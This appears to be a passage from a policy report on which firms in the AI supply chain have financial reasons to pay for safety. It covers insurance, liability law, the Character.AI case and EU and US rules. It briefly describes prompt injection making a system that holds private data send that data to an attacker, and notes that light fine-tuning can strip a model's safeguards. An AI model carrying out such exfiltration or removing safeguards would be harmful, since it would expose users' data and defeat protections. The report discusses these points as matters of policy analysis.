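Nvidia makes far more money from AI than Anthropic or OpenAI does. In the three months to 25 October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and a net profit of $65.3 billion. That profit was more than twice the combined third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both ran at an operating loss that quarter.

Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, find that chip companies are already rich, developers probably lose money once they count research and training, and application firms are still finding out which products sell. Whether any of the profit pays for safety depends on which harms cost each firm money and what the firm can do about them.

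### Chip makers

Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 of sales after production costs. A single patient's injury does not affect that profit, but a scandal that put buyers off AI would. If such a scandal cut Nvidia's data-centre sales by 1% for a quarter, the company would lose about $1.1 billion of revenue and $800 million of gross profit. Because it has so much to lose, Nvidia resembles the large firm in Varian's example, which pays for shared work even though others free-ride.

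Nvidia's incentive is weaker than those sums suggest. Gertz and Kilcrease expect demand for AI chips to exceed supply in the near term, so a modest drop in demand might shorten Nvidia's queue of customers without reducing its sales. Nvidia would also share the benefit of anything that made AI more trusted with rival chip designers, which had about a third of the market by the end of 2025.

Nvidia gives safety tools away. In March 2026 it released *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026), a filter that labels text and images as safe or unsafe. Version 3.5, released in June, can also apply a customer's own rules and briefly explain its decision, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026). An application firm could, for example, write a rule about callers who mention breathlessness. Both filters build on a safety dataset that Nvidia publishes, which other firms can use to train their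 own filters.

Filters also help to sell chips. Nvidia's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* describes another filter and notes that Nvidia designs or optimises its models for its own hardware. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safety guardrails take up 5% to 16% of the computing cost of running leading models. A host that added guardrails for the first time would therefore need 5% to 19% more computing. If a developer found a way to train the model itself to give safer answers, that might protect as many people without selling extra chips. Nvidia thus has more reason to pay for filters than for research that makes them unnecessary.

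Nvidia's terms for version 3.5 make users responsible for complying with the law. The company pays the fixed cost of building the filter, and its customers pay to run it and deal with what it misses.

Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members will build and share open tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says they will repair and disclose vulnerabilities, building on the work of Akrites. That should help with flaws in ordinary software, but much less with a model that gives bad medical advice. Nvidia's work with Gray Swan on 12 new benchmarks is more relevant to that problem.

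Nvidia could afford to do much more on AI safety. Its operating expenses for the quarter, which include all its research, were $9.2 billion, while it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. It doesn't report its safety spending separately.

### Large clouds and low-price hosts

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have about two-thirds of the world's cloud market. Gertz and Kilcrease describe computing power as a mostly undifferentiated product, but say the large cloud providers have earned substantial profits because few rivals can match their scale. Many of the large providers' customers are big companies whose lawyers and security staff can block a purchase, so safety features can help close a sale.

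Microsoft runs filters by default on the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud and monitors their use for abuse. Some approved customers can opt out of parts of this. Amazon sells filters as a separate service, Bedrock Guardrails, and charges by the amount of text checked, so customers who choose the service pay Amazon directly for safety work.

Cloud providers have the clearest reason to act when misuse is also theft. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had sued a group that used stolen customer keys to produce harmful images with its Azure OpenAI service. The group was using computing time that somebody else would be billed for, so Microsoft would have wanted to stop it even if the images had been harmless.

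Other misuse is harder for a cloud provider to notice, because business customers also pay for privacy. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft could have ended the services at any time, but it learned what they were being used for from the newspaper's reporting. The company said it had checked its own business records but had not looked at the customer's content.

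Low-price hosts have less reason to pay for filters, since a host that drops them can undercut the rest. If guardrails make up 5% to 16% of computing costs, a host without them can cut its price by nearly that much. Baseten's contract leaves guardrails to the customer. A host could specialise in healthcare and charge extra for a good filter, but only if clinics or their suppliers could tell that the filter worked.

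A host can do more about misuse when it runs the model itself than when it only rents out the machine. When the host runs the model, each request and answer passes through its software. The host can filter both, limit how many requests an account makes, close the account, or replace a faulty model for everyone at once. If the customer rents a bare machine and installs the model on it, the host generally sees only how hard the chips are working and who is paying, though it can still switch the machine off.

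A host can't inspect or switch off a model that a customer has downloaded and runs on its own computer. This limits what a host gains by catching someone who is trying to make a pathogen, because that person can move to a less careful host or, if the model is small enough, to a private machine. The largest open models need more chips than most people have, so hosts could make misuse of those models considerably harder if nearly all hosts checked for it, but no single host has much commercial reason to start before the others.

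### A site with three million models

Hugging Face is closer to a library than a cloud, although it also runs some models. It has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, about 18 days of Nvidia's profit at its latest rate.

The site scans uploaded files for malicious code that could attack whoever downloads them. It can also put a warning on a model, make people request access, or remove the model. None of this affects copies people have already downloaded. Like other hosts, the site protects best against harm to its own users.

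Testing how the models behave would be a much bigger job, but Nvidia could easily afford it. Testing 3 million models once at $100 each would cost $300 million, less than half a day's profit for Nvidia. Testing the thousand most popular models at $10,000 each would cost $10 million and would probably be more useful, since hardly anyone uses most of the rest. The site could show the results next to the download button, where buyers would see them before choosing.

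Huang writes that Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation on Hugging Face, but he gives no budget. He also promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face has little reason to turn models away if it aims to host them all, and Nvidia, its new owner, gains when people run more models. Publishing test results would suit both companies better than removing models.

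### Application firms and the organisations that use their products

An application firm loses money when its product's failures drive customers away. Suppose the maker of the clinic's phone assistant has 200 clinics as customers, each paying $500 a month, or $1.2 million a year in total. If a missed blood clot made the news and 20 clinics left, the firm would lose $120,000 a year. Spending $50,000 a year on testing the assistant with emergency calls would pay for itself if it prevented one such incident every two years. This incentive would lead firms to pay for testing such as Sully's weekly benchmarks.

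Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses to demand more safety than consumers do, especially in regulated industries, where a failure can damage a company's reputation or get it sued. Consumers may worry about theft of their own data, but they have little reason to think about risks to everyone else. A firm that sells to hospitals therefore has more reason to test its product than one that sells a chatbot to the public and earns money by keeping people talking.

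Even careful business buyers struggle to find out how safe a product is. Gertz and Kilcrease observe that developers write model cards mainly for other technical people, and that independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and METR also write for researchers. A hospital that wants a safe product may therefore buy a riskier one by mistake, or buy nothing.

Sector rules can make firms test what buyers can't check. Under English health-service standards, both the maker of a clinical system and the organisation using it must keep a log of hazards to patients and appoint a clinician to oversee safety. In April 2025 NHS England told suppliers and users of AI note-taking tools to follow these standards. The log for a phone assistant, for example, would obviously include the risk of missing a blood clot.

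The log wouldn't show that somebody could use the same underlying model to help make a pathogen. No clinic would pay extra for a test of that, and the test would do little good, because a person who wanted to misuse an open-weight model would download it instead of using the clinic's assistant. The application firm can't retrain every copy of the model either. It can stop its own assistant from answering questions unrelated to appointments, which it may want to do anyway because long answers cost money. Even a conscientious application firm would therefore get more safety for its money by testing its own product than by testing the underlying model.

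Application firms and deployers are close enough to some outsiders to protect them, such as rejected loan applicants. These applicants bring a lender no revenue, so it has little commercial reason to check whether its software treated them fairly. The law can give it a financial reason. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over claims that its automated lending decisions had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

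Deployers' main safety expense is staff time. Healthwatch Doncaster's report, for example, describes surgeries that assigned someone to check the phone assistant. A clinic can also write a contract that makes its supplier pay for mistakes, but if the supplier is a small firm, that promise may be worth little unless an insurer backs it.

### How a premium could reward safety

An insurer pays its customers' claims, so it gains when they have fewer accidents. Suppose the maker of the phone assistant has a 2% chance each year of facing a $2 million claim. The expected loss is $40,000, and the insurer charges $50,000 to cover this and its own costs. If a set of tests would halve the chance of a claim, the insurer could cut the premium to $30,000, and the firm would pay up to $20,000 a year for the tests. The firm gets the lower premium before anyone is hurt. Even a firm too small to pay a $2 million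 claim itself would benefit, provided that its customers or the law require it to have insurance.

For this to work, the insurer has to know which firms are careful. The Geneva Association (2026), a research group funded by insurers, surveyed business customers and studied whether insurers can cover generative AI. It named unequal information among the biggest obstacles, and found that firms which use generative AI heavily, or have already had a serious incident with it, tend to be the most interested in cover. If an insurer charges everyone the same, these firms will buy and the safer ones may not, which pushes up the premium for those who remain.

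*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds encouraging precedents for insurers improving safety in other industries. Researchers used malpractice insurers' claims records to develop safer practices for anaesthetists, and premiums fell. Insurers came to expect the UL mark, which shows that an electrical product has passed a safety test, and lawmakers later wrote it into the rules. Car insurers jointly fund crash research through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which reduces free-riding.

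AI insurers could do similar work, because an insurer with many phone-assistant firms as customers can pool their claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers will begin with frequent, labour-intensive tests and later rely on usage data from clouds and model developers. But unlike an electrical appliance, an AI product can change every few weeks after it passes its test, so an insurer may still be collecting claims about one model when its customers have moved to the next.

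Insurers can make some checks without a history of claims. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an AI system that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out. A prompt injection can make such a system send the data to an attacker. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that firms should fix this design before they get cover. An insurer could spot the design in a description of the product, without testing the model.

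### New exclusions and new policies

Until recently, most business insurance didn't mention AI, so ordinary policies might pay for an accident involving it. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after "silent cyber", the cover for hacking that insurers once gave by accident (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts the standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

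Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three AI exclusions. The widest removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy. The second removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to policies covering finished products and completed work. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk defines generative AI to include any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, so a phone assistant would almost certainly count.

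The insurer Berkley had already gone further in 2025. Its "absolute" exclusion removes claims over almost any use or development of AI from several kinds of professional and management insurance. In July 2026 it was unclear how many insurers would adopt such wording. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal she expected it to spread quickly, though some insurers would probably prefer to cover AI and charge more. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

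An insurance exclusion leaves a large firm, such as a hospital chain, to pay for accidents itself, which gives it more reason to prevent them. A small application firm that couldn't pay a large claim anyway gains no such reason, and it loses an insurer that might have required tests.

Other insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla launched a liability policy backed by the Lloyd's market in April 2025, and AIUC, a start-up that combines insurance with audits of AI agents, launched publicly that July. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that insurers including CFC are adding AI to their existing professional and cyber policies. It also cites a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already lost money because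 of AI.

Cowbell, an American insurer, will sell a policy from 1 January 2027 that pays for much of incident response. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the costs of investigating a fault, isolating the AI tool, preserving evidence, correcting bad output and telling the people who received it. The policy may also cover claims for bodily injury. If the clinic had such a policy and noticed the fault, it might have money to find and warn other patients who got the same bad advice about a swollen leg.

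Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. They found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type, with some offering cover for false answers and others for falling performance or copyright claims. They relied on insurers' public statements and acknowledge that the actual contracts would probably cover less.

### Why one shared model is hard to insure

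Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 application firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If the firms' accidents are independent, it will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so a $20 million reserve is nearly always enough.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms build on the same model, and the only risk is a fault in it that harms a customer of every firm at once. Each firm still has a 1% chance of an accident each year, and the insurer's expected cost is still $10 million a year. But in a bad year the insurer owes $1 billion. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking their money, the $20 million reserve for independent accidents costs $1 million a year, and the $1 billion reserve for the shared model costs $50 million. Each firm's premium is therefore $11,000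 with independent accidents and $60,000 with the shared model.

Real portfolios fall between these cases, but insurers take the problem seriously. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but couldn't easily price a mistake by an AI provider that caused "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" for many customers. Leung and colleagues call this the clearest new problem in insuring AI. Lyons adds that insurers have little history of losses from which to estimate how often it might happen.

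Commoditization could help a little if it leads firms to spread their business over many models. But it could also make things worse, because a cheap open-weight model can attract thousands of application firms within weeks.

Insurers can protect themselves by capping what they pay for any one event or by excluding faults in a shared model. The premium then no longer reflects the largest losses, so the insured firm gets no discount for reducing them. The firm couldn't repair the shared model, but a higher premium might persuade it to choose a different one. If insurers charged different premiums for different models, developers would have a reason to compete for lower premiums. The damage from an epidemic would far exceed any policy's limit, and the application firms that buy most of these policies would be unlikely to be held responsible.

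### Incentives by type of firm

The ratings below are inferred from what each firm sells and cover faults that its customers would notice. Nearly all would drop to weak or none for harm that affects only outsiders, unless a law or contract made the firm pay.

| Firm | Research | Testing | Incident response | Does observed spending agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Weak | Weak | None | Mostly. Nvidia funds filters, data and benchmarks, but little compared with its profit |
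| Large cloud | Weak | Weak | Strong on its own servers | Yes. Microsoft filters and monitors use, and sued over stolen access |
| Low-price host | None | Weak | Weak | Yes. Baseten's contract leaves guardrails to customers |
| Model-sharing site | None | Weak | Weak | Yes. Hugging Face scans for malicious code, which protects its own users |
| Closed-model developer | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partly. Results vary widely, and no developer publishes a safety budget |
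| Open-weight developer with no other large business | Weak | Weak | None for downloaded copies | Probably. Older models scored worse on safety, but the sample is small |
| Application firm | None | Strong for its own product | Strong | Yes for Sully, which tests weekly; little evidence for smaller firms |
| Deployer | None | Weak | Strong | Partly. Some surgeries gave staff the job of checking, and many did not |
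| Insurer | Weak alone, stronger if insurers share the cost | Strong if it can price the risk | Strong for faults it covers | Too early to say. Some insurers fund audits or response, and others exclude AI |

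## Whom the law holds responsible

Liability can give a firm a reason to protect people who pay it nothing, because it may have to compensate them after an accident. How well this works depends on which firm the law holds responsible and whether that firm can afford the compensation.

### Two ideas about who should pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 50 firms build applications on a model that mistakes the signs of a blood clot for a strain. If the developer can retrain the model for $100,000, while each firm would need its own $10,000 filter, the developer should pay, because the filters would cost $500,000 in total. But if the fault comes from one firm's instruction to offer every caller the next free appointment, that firm should pay, because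 it can delete the instruction for almost nothing.

A court would struggle to estimate the cost of every possible fix, so Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier test in 1972. The court asks only which party was best placed to compare the cost of precautions with the cost of accidents and to act on that comparison. For a fault in the weights, that party is usually the developer, and for a fault in the product, it is the application firm.

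The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why holding the right party liable may not be enough to make it prevent harm. The phone-assistant firm from the insurance example has a 2% chance each year of a $2 million claim and can halve that chance by testing. The tests prevent $20,000 of expected harm a year. But if the firm owns only $200,000, it can't lose more than that, so the tests save it just $2,000 a year in expected losses. If they cost $3,000 a year, it will skip them.

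That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing, so the same firm would run the tests. They cost $3,000, while skipping them carries an expected loss of $4,000 (2% of $200,000). A negligence rule therefore gives a poor firm a stronger reason to be careful, although a firm with less than $150,000 would skip the tests under either rule. A negligence rule also requires a court to know which tests a careful firm would have run, and there is little settled practice for AI products.

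### Character.AI

Character.AI ran an app where people talked to chatbots that played characters. It trained its own model, so it was both developer and application firm. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, came from Google. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with the app's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, the founders and Google.

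In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed. The defendants argued that the Character.AI app was a service and that its output was protected speech. The court was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, cites the case as evidence that courts are extending this approach from social media to AI systems.

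The distinction would matter to the clinic's patient, because bad advice about her calf looks like content, which American courts don't generally treat as a product. Her lawyer would do better to argue that the assistant had a design defect because it had no rule for transferring breathless callers to a human.

The court's reasoning about Google matters more for the rest of the supply chain. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot's design and supplied the chips it ran on. The court reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology like what Google had made public. But the alleged contribution went further, so Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component. The court also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI, partly because Google had tailored its cloud services to the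 company. A host that sells everyone the same service would be harder to sue on that ground.

None of this established that Google was responsible, because at that stage the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Google denied them. *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that a spokesperson told Law360 that Google had not made the app or any part of it. No trial tested the point. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle this and other families' cases without admitting liability. The founders and Google were parties to the agreement in Garcia's case, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell who paid or how much.

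Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. A court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attributes the filing to high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits.

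On 2 December, Character.ai announced the results of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the models with a bid of just over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court had scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

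The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that it asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) describes such sales as a common tool because they are quicker than sales outside bankruptcy. A buyer pays more for a business without old lawsuits, which can help the creditors. But anyone with an unpaid claim then has to seek payment from the sale money, usually after secured lenders and the lawyers running the case.

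The two bids together come to about 2% of the $2.7 billion that Google agreed to pay in 2024 to license Character.AI's model, in a deal that also took the founders back to Google. Garcia's complaint alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". A firm can therefore become judgment-proof between the harm and the judgment if its money and best staff leave. Families who could also sue Google had a much richer defendant. In November 2026 Google faced another suit, over its own chatbot, which allegedly helped a 13-year-old girl plan suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). Google could afford to pay that claim if it succeeded.

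The lawsuits probably made the app safer. In October 2025, as cases mounted and regulators investigated, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. The sale also excludes minors' accounts. State attorneys general had told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The threat of liability changed the company's behavior while it still had a business to protect, and regulators had to take over once it no longer had one.

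### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

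Every developer must follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers must also keep technical documents and give application firms the information they need, unless they release the model free under a genuine open-source licence. Developers with this exemption therefore don't have to tell application firms what the model can and can't do, which the clinic's supplier would need to know before testing it.

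The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, even if they give the weights away.

The model Sully uses is probably below the threshold. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b reports 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision most often used for training, so the total is less than 8 × 10²⁴.

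A firm that modifies a model can become its provider in law. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. A small firm's fine-tuning will fall far below that. Fine-tuning takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token, and gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters. Training it on 100 million tokens of phone calls would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The rule spares small firms some paperwork, but a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards, so the danger of a change doesn't depend on how much computing it took.

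The Act's strictest rules for products cover "high-risk" uses, including the triage of emergency patients. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. They left the duties on general-purpose models in place. A firm that markets its assistant only for booking appointments may avoid the high-risk rules altogether, even though sick people will call it and describe their symptoms.

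The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product, and each owes the victim the full amount. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

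A manufacturer also stays responsible for defects that its updates cause, or that it fails to fix with a safety update, as long as it still controls the product. A closed developer keeps that control, but an open developer gives it up when somebody downloads the weights.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". If a company builds such software into a product, the company is liable for it, not the volunteers who wrote it. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a firm that gives away a model to sell more chips or cloud computing. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, treats an intention to earn money from other services as a sign of commercial activity.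 Courts might interpret the directive the same way, but no such case has reached them yet.

Since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of its other duties start in December 2027, including lighter ones for open-source "stewards", such as the foundations that support widely used free software without selling it. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software it helps to develop, but it can't be fined. The Act would cover the program that runs a downloaded model, but it is less clear whether it covers the weights alone. Either way, its rules on security flaws don't cover a model's wrong answers, such as one about a swollen calf.

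The EU had planned another directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI. The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

### What American law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. It has no exemption for open weights. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of their risk assessment before releasing a new model. A developer mostly has to do what it promised, because SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular tests.

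The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause over $1 billion in damage. One missed blood clot falls far short of that. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, none of which goes to victims. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

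New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, but New York will require incident reports sooner and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

| Law | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under its code of practice | Developers of systemic-risk models | A death linked to the model | 10 days |
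| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | A flaw that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours for the first warning |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | A safety incident | 72 hours |

For ordinary injuries, Americans rely mainly on state product-liability and negligence law, as Garcia did. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred firms that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

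Federal law could override, or pre-empt, the state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would replace them but leave state child-safety laws alone. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 binds developers unless Congress or a court sets it aside. The threat of being overridden may already discourage other states from passing stricter laws.

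### Four versions of the clinic's assistant

How these rules apply to the clinic depends on where its supplier got the model. The table assumes a clinic in the EU and an assistant that went on the market after 9 December 2026.

| Model | Who owes testing | Who owes reporting | Who can be made to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, used as sold | The developer, if the model poses systemic risk | The developer, on the same condition | The application firm, and the developer if its model was defective |
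| Open-weight, unchanged | The developer, on the same condition | The developer, if it hears of the incident | The application firm, and the developer only if the release was commercial |
| Open-weight, modified by the application firm | Nobody, for the modified model | Nobody, for faults the modification caused | The application firm |
| Open-weight, modified anonymously and served from abroad | The developer, for the original only | In practice, nobody | A local firm that built on it, if there is one |

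In all four cases, if the assistant counted as high-risk or as a medical device, the application firm would also have to test it and report serious incidents.

With a closed model, joint liability partly solves Shavell's problem. Suppose a court awards the patient €2 million and the application firm has only €200,000. If the model was defective, the developer has to pay the other €1.8 million. If the only fault was the application firm's instruction to keep calls short, the developer owes nothing and the patient has to rely on the firm's insurance, if it has any. She can also sue the clinic if its staff were careless. A host such as Baseten may also count as a component maker, and its contract with the application firm wouldn't bind her.

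With an unchanged open-weight model, the patient may recover far less even if the fault is identical. She has to show that the developer released the model commercially, which is easier if the same company also charges for access to it. In Florida she would also have to contend with the court's reasoning about Google, that publishing technology isn't the same as supplying a component. That reasoning concerned general technology, and a file of weights installed in a product looks much more like a component, so the question is open. A developer can also clearly exclude the EU market. If an application firm uses the model there anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that firm as the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties.

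Once the application firm has fine-tuned the model, the original developer has a good defence: it can argue that the fault wasn't there when it released the weights. Proving or disproving this would mean running the same calls through both versions, which is easy if someone kept a copy of the modified weights and the instructions. Liability falls on the firm that made the change, as Calabresi would want, but that is often the poorest firm in the chain.

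In the last version, someone strips the safeguards from an open model and sells access through a foreign website under a false name. This person is the hardest to hold liable, although European law formally applies to them. For ordinary imports, the directive lets a victim sue the importer or, failing that, sometimes the shop or online marketplace. But a website that answers users directly has no importer. If an application firm in the EU builds its assistant on the service, it is liable as the manufacturer and has nobody to recover the money from. If the patient uses the website herself, she may get nothing unless her country has a compensation fund for such cases, which the directive permits but doesn't require.

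### Liability without a fee

When an application firm has a paid contract with a provider, moving liability from one to the other only changes the fee, as Tsoy's model showed. Suppose 1,000 application firms use an AI model whose faults cause $100 of expected damage a year at each firm. If the law makes a closed developer pay, the developer adds $100 to each firm's annual bill. An open developer would owe the same $100,000 a year but couldn't pass it on this way, because it doesn't bill the firms that use its model.

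A developer with a cloud business could try to recover the money from its cloud customers. If 200 of the 1,000 firms rent its machines, it would have to charge each an extra $500. Those firms could avoid the charge by moving to another host that runs the same weights.

Because the open developer can't pass the cost on, liability affects its decisions more strongly. Suppose it can halve the damage by spending $30,000 on training. The training saves it $50,000 in liability, so if it releases the model, it will pay for the training and bear a total cost of $80,000. It will give the public this safer model for free only if the release is worth more than that to it. Otherwise, it will keep the weights to itself.

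### Whether to spare open developers

The best argument for an exemption is that liability can prevent releases that do more good than harm. In the example above, if the free model saves each of the 1,000 firms $1,000 a year, the release is worth $1 million to them and does at most $100,000 of damage. A university that gains only a little prestige from the release would still cancel it to avoid liability. The application firm is also better placed to correct its own product, and it, not the university, earns money from the clinic.

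However, exempting open-weight developers from liability leaves many application firms to deal separately with the same fault in the weights, and they may not have the money to pay damages if they miss it. An exemption also rewards irreversibly releasing a risky model, because the company could escape liability by doing so. And many open-weight developers are companies such as Nvidia and Alibaba, rather than universities, and their other businesses gain from the release.

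The commercial test in the EU directive seems a sensible compromise for ordinary faults, provided that courts count a model as commercial when its developer gives it away to sell something else. Such a developer usually gains enough from the release to go ahead despite the liability, and it can afford to pay damages. A narrower reading of "commercial" would exempt the richest firms in the supply chain along with the volunteers.

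The argument over exemptions matters much less for catastrophes. No developer could pay the damages from an epidemic, and the victims might never learn which model helped cause it. A duty to test before release doesn't depend on the developer's wealth or on tracing the harm afterwards. The EU imposes that duty on developers of the largest models, open or closed, but a fine-tuned copy with its safeguards removed can circulate without anyone having to test it again.

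## What happens when a fault is found in a widely used model

Once a faulty model is in use, protecting patients takes six steps. Somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to a layer of the supply chain, report it, fix the fault, apply the fix to every copy of the model, and tell the people affected. Who can take each step depends largely on whether the developer still controls the running model.

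Suppose 50 application firms have built phone assistants on the same model, and each assistant handles 20,000 calls a month. In one call out of 100,000, the model mistakes the signs of a blood clot for a strain. Together the assistants give ten dangerous answers for every month the fault goes unfixed.

### The six steps with a closed model

The patient or her hospital will notice the harm first, but they may not connect it with a phone call. If one such patient in five complains, the 50 firms together receive two complaints a month, but each firm gets only one about every two years. The developer's machines produced all ten answers, so the developer could find the pattern if it kept the conversations, had permission to read them and knew what to look for. But it would have to pay for that search before it had lost any customers, and if it doesn't search, the fault may stay hidden until somebody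 sues.

Tracing the fault is mainly a job for the application firm, which has the logs and wrote the instructions. It can replay the call with and without its instructions to see whether they or the model cause the error. Models don't give the same answer every time, so the firm has to repeat the test. If the model is wrong one time in twenty, it takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The computing costs very little, but a clinician has to judge the answers, and the developer may have changed the model since the call. A firm in a hurry can skip all this and tell its assistant to transfer anyone who mentions a swollen leg. That protects its own callers but does nothing for people using the other 49 products.

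Once the firm has fixed its own product, it gains little by reporting the fault. A report would help 49 competitors and put in writing that the firm's product gave dangerous advice. The clinic could report the fault instead, but may not know which model answers its phone. Legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents don't help if the developer never hears of the incident.

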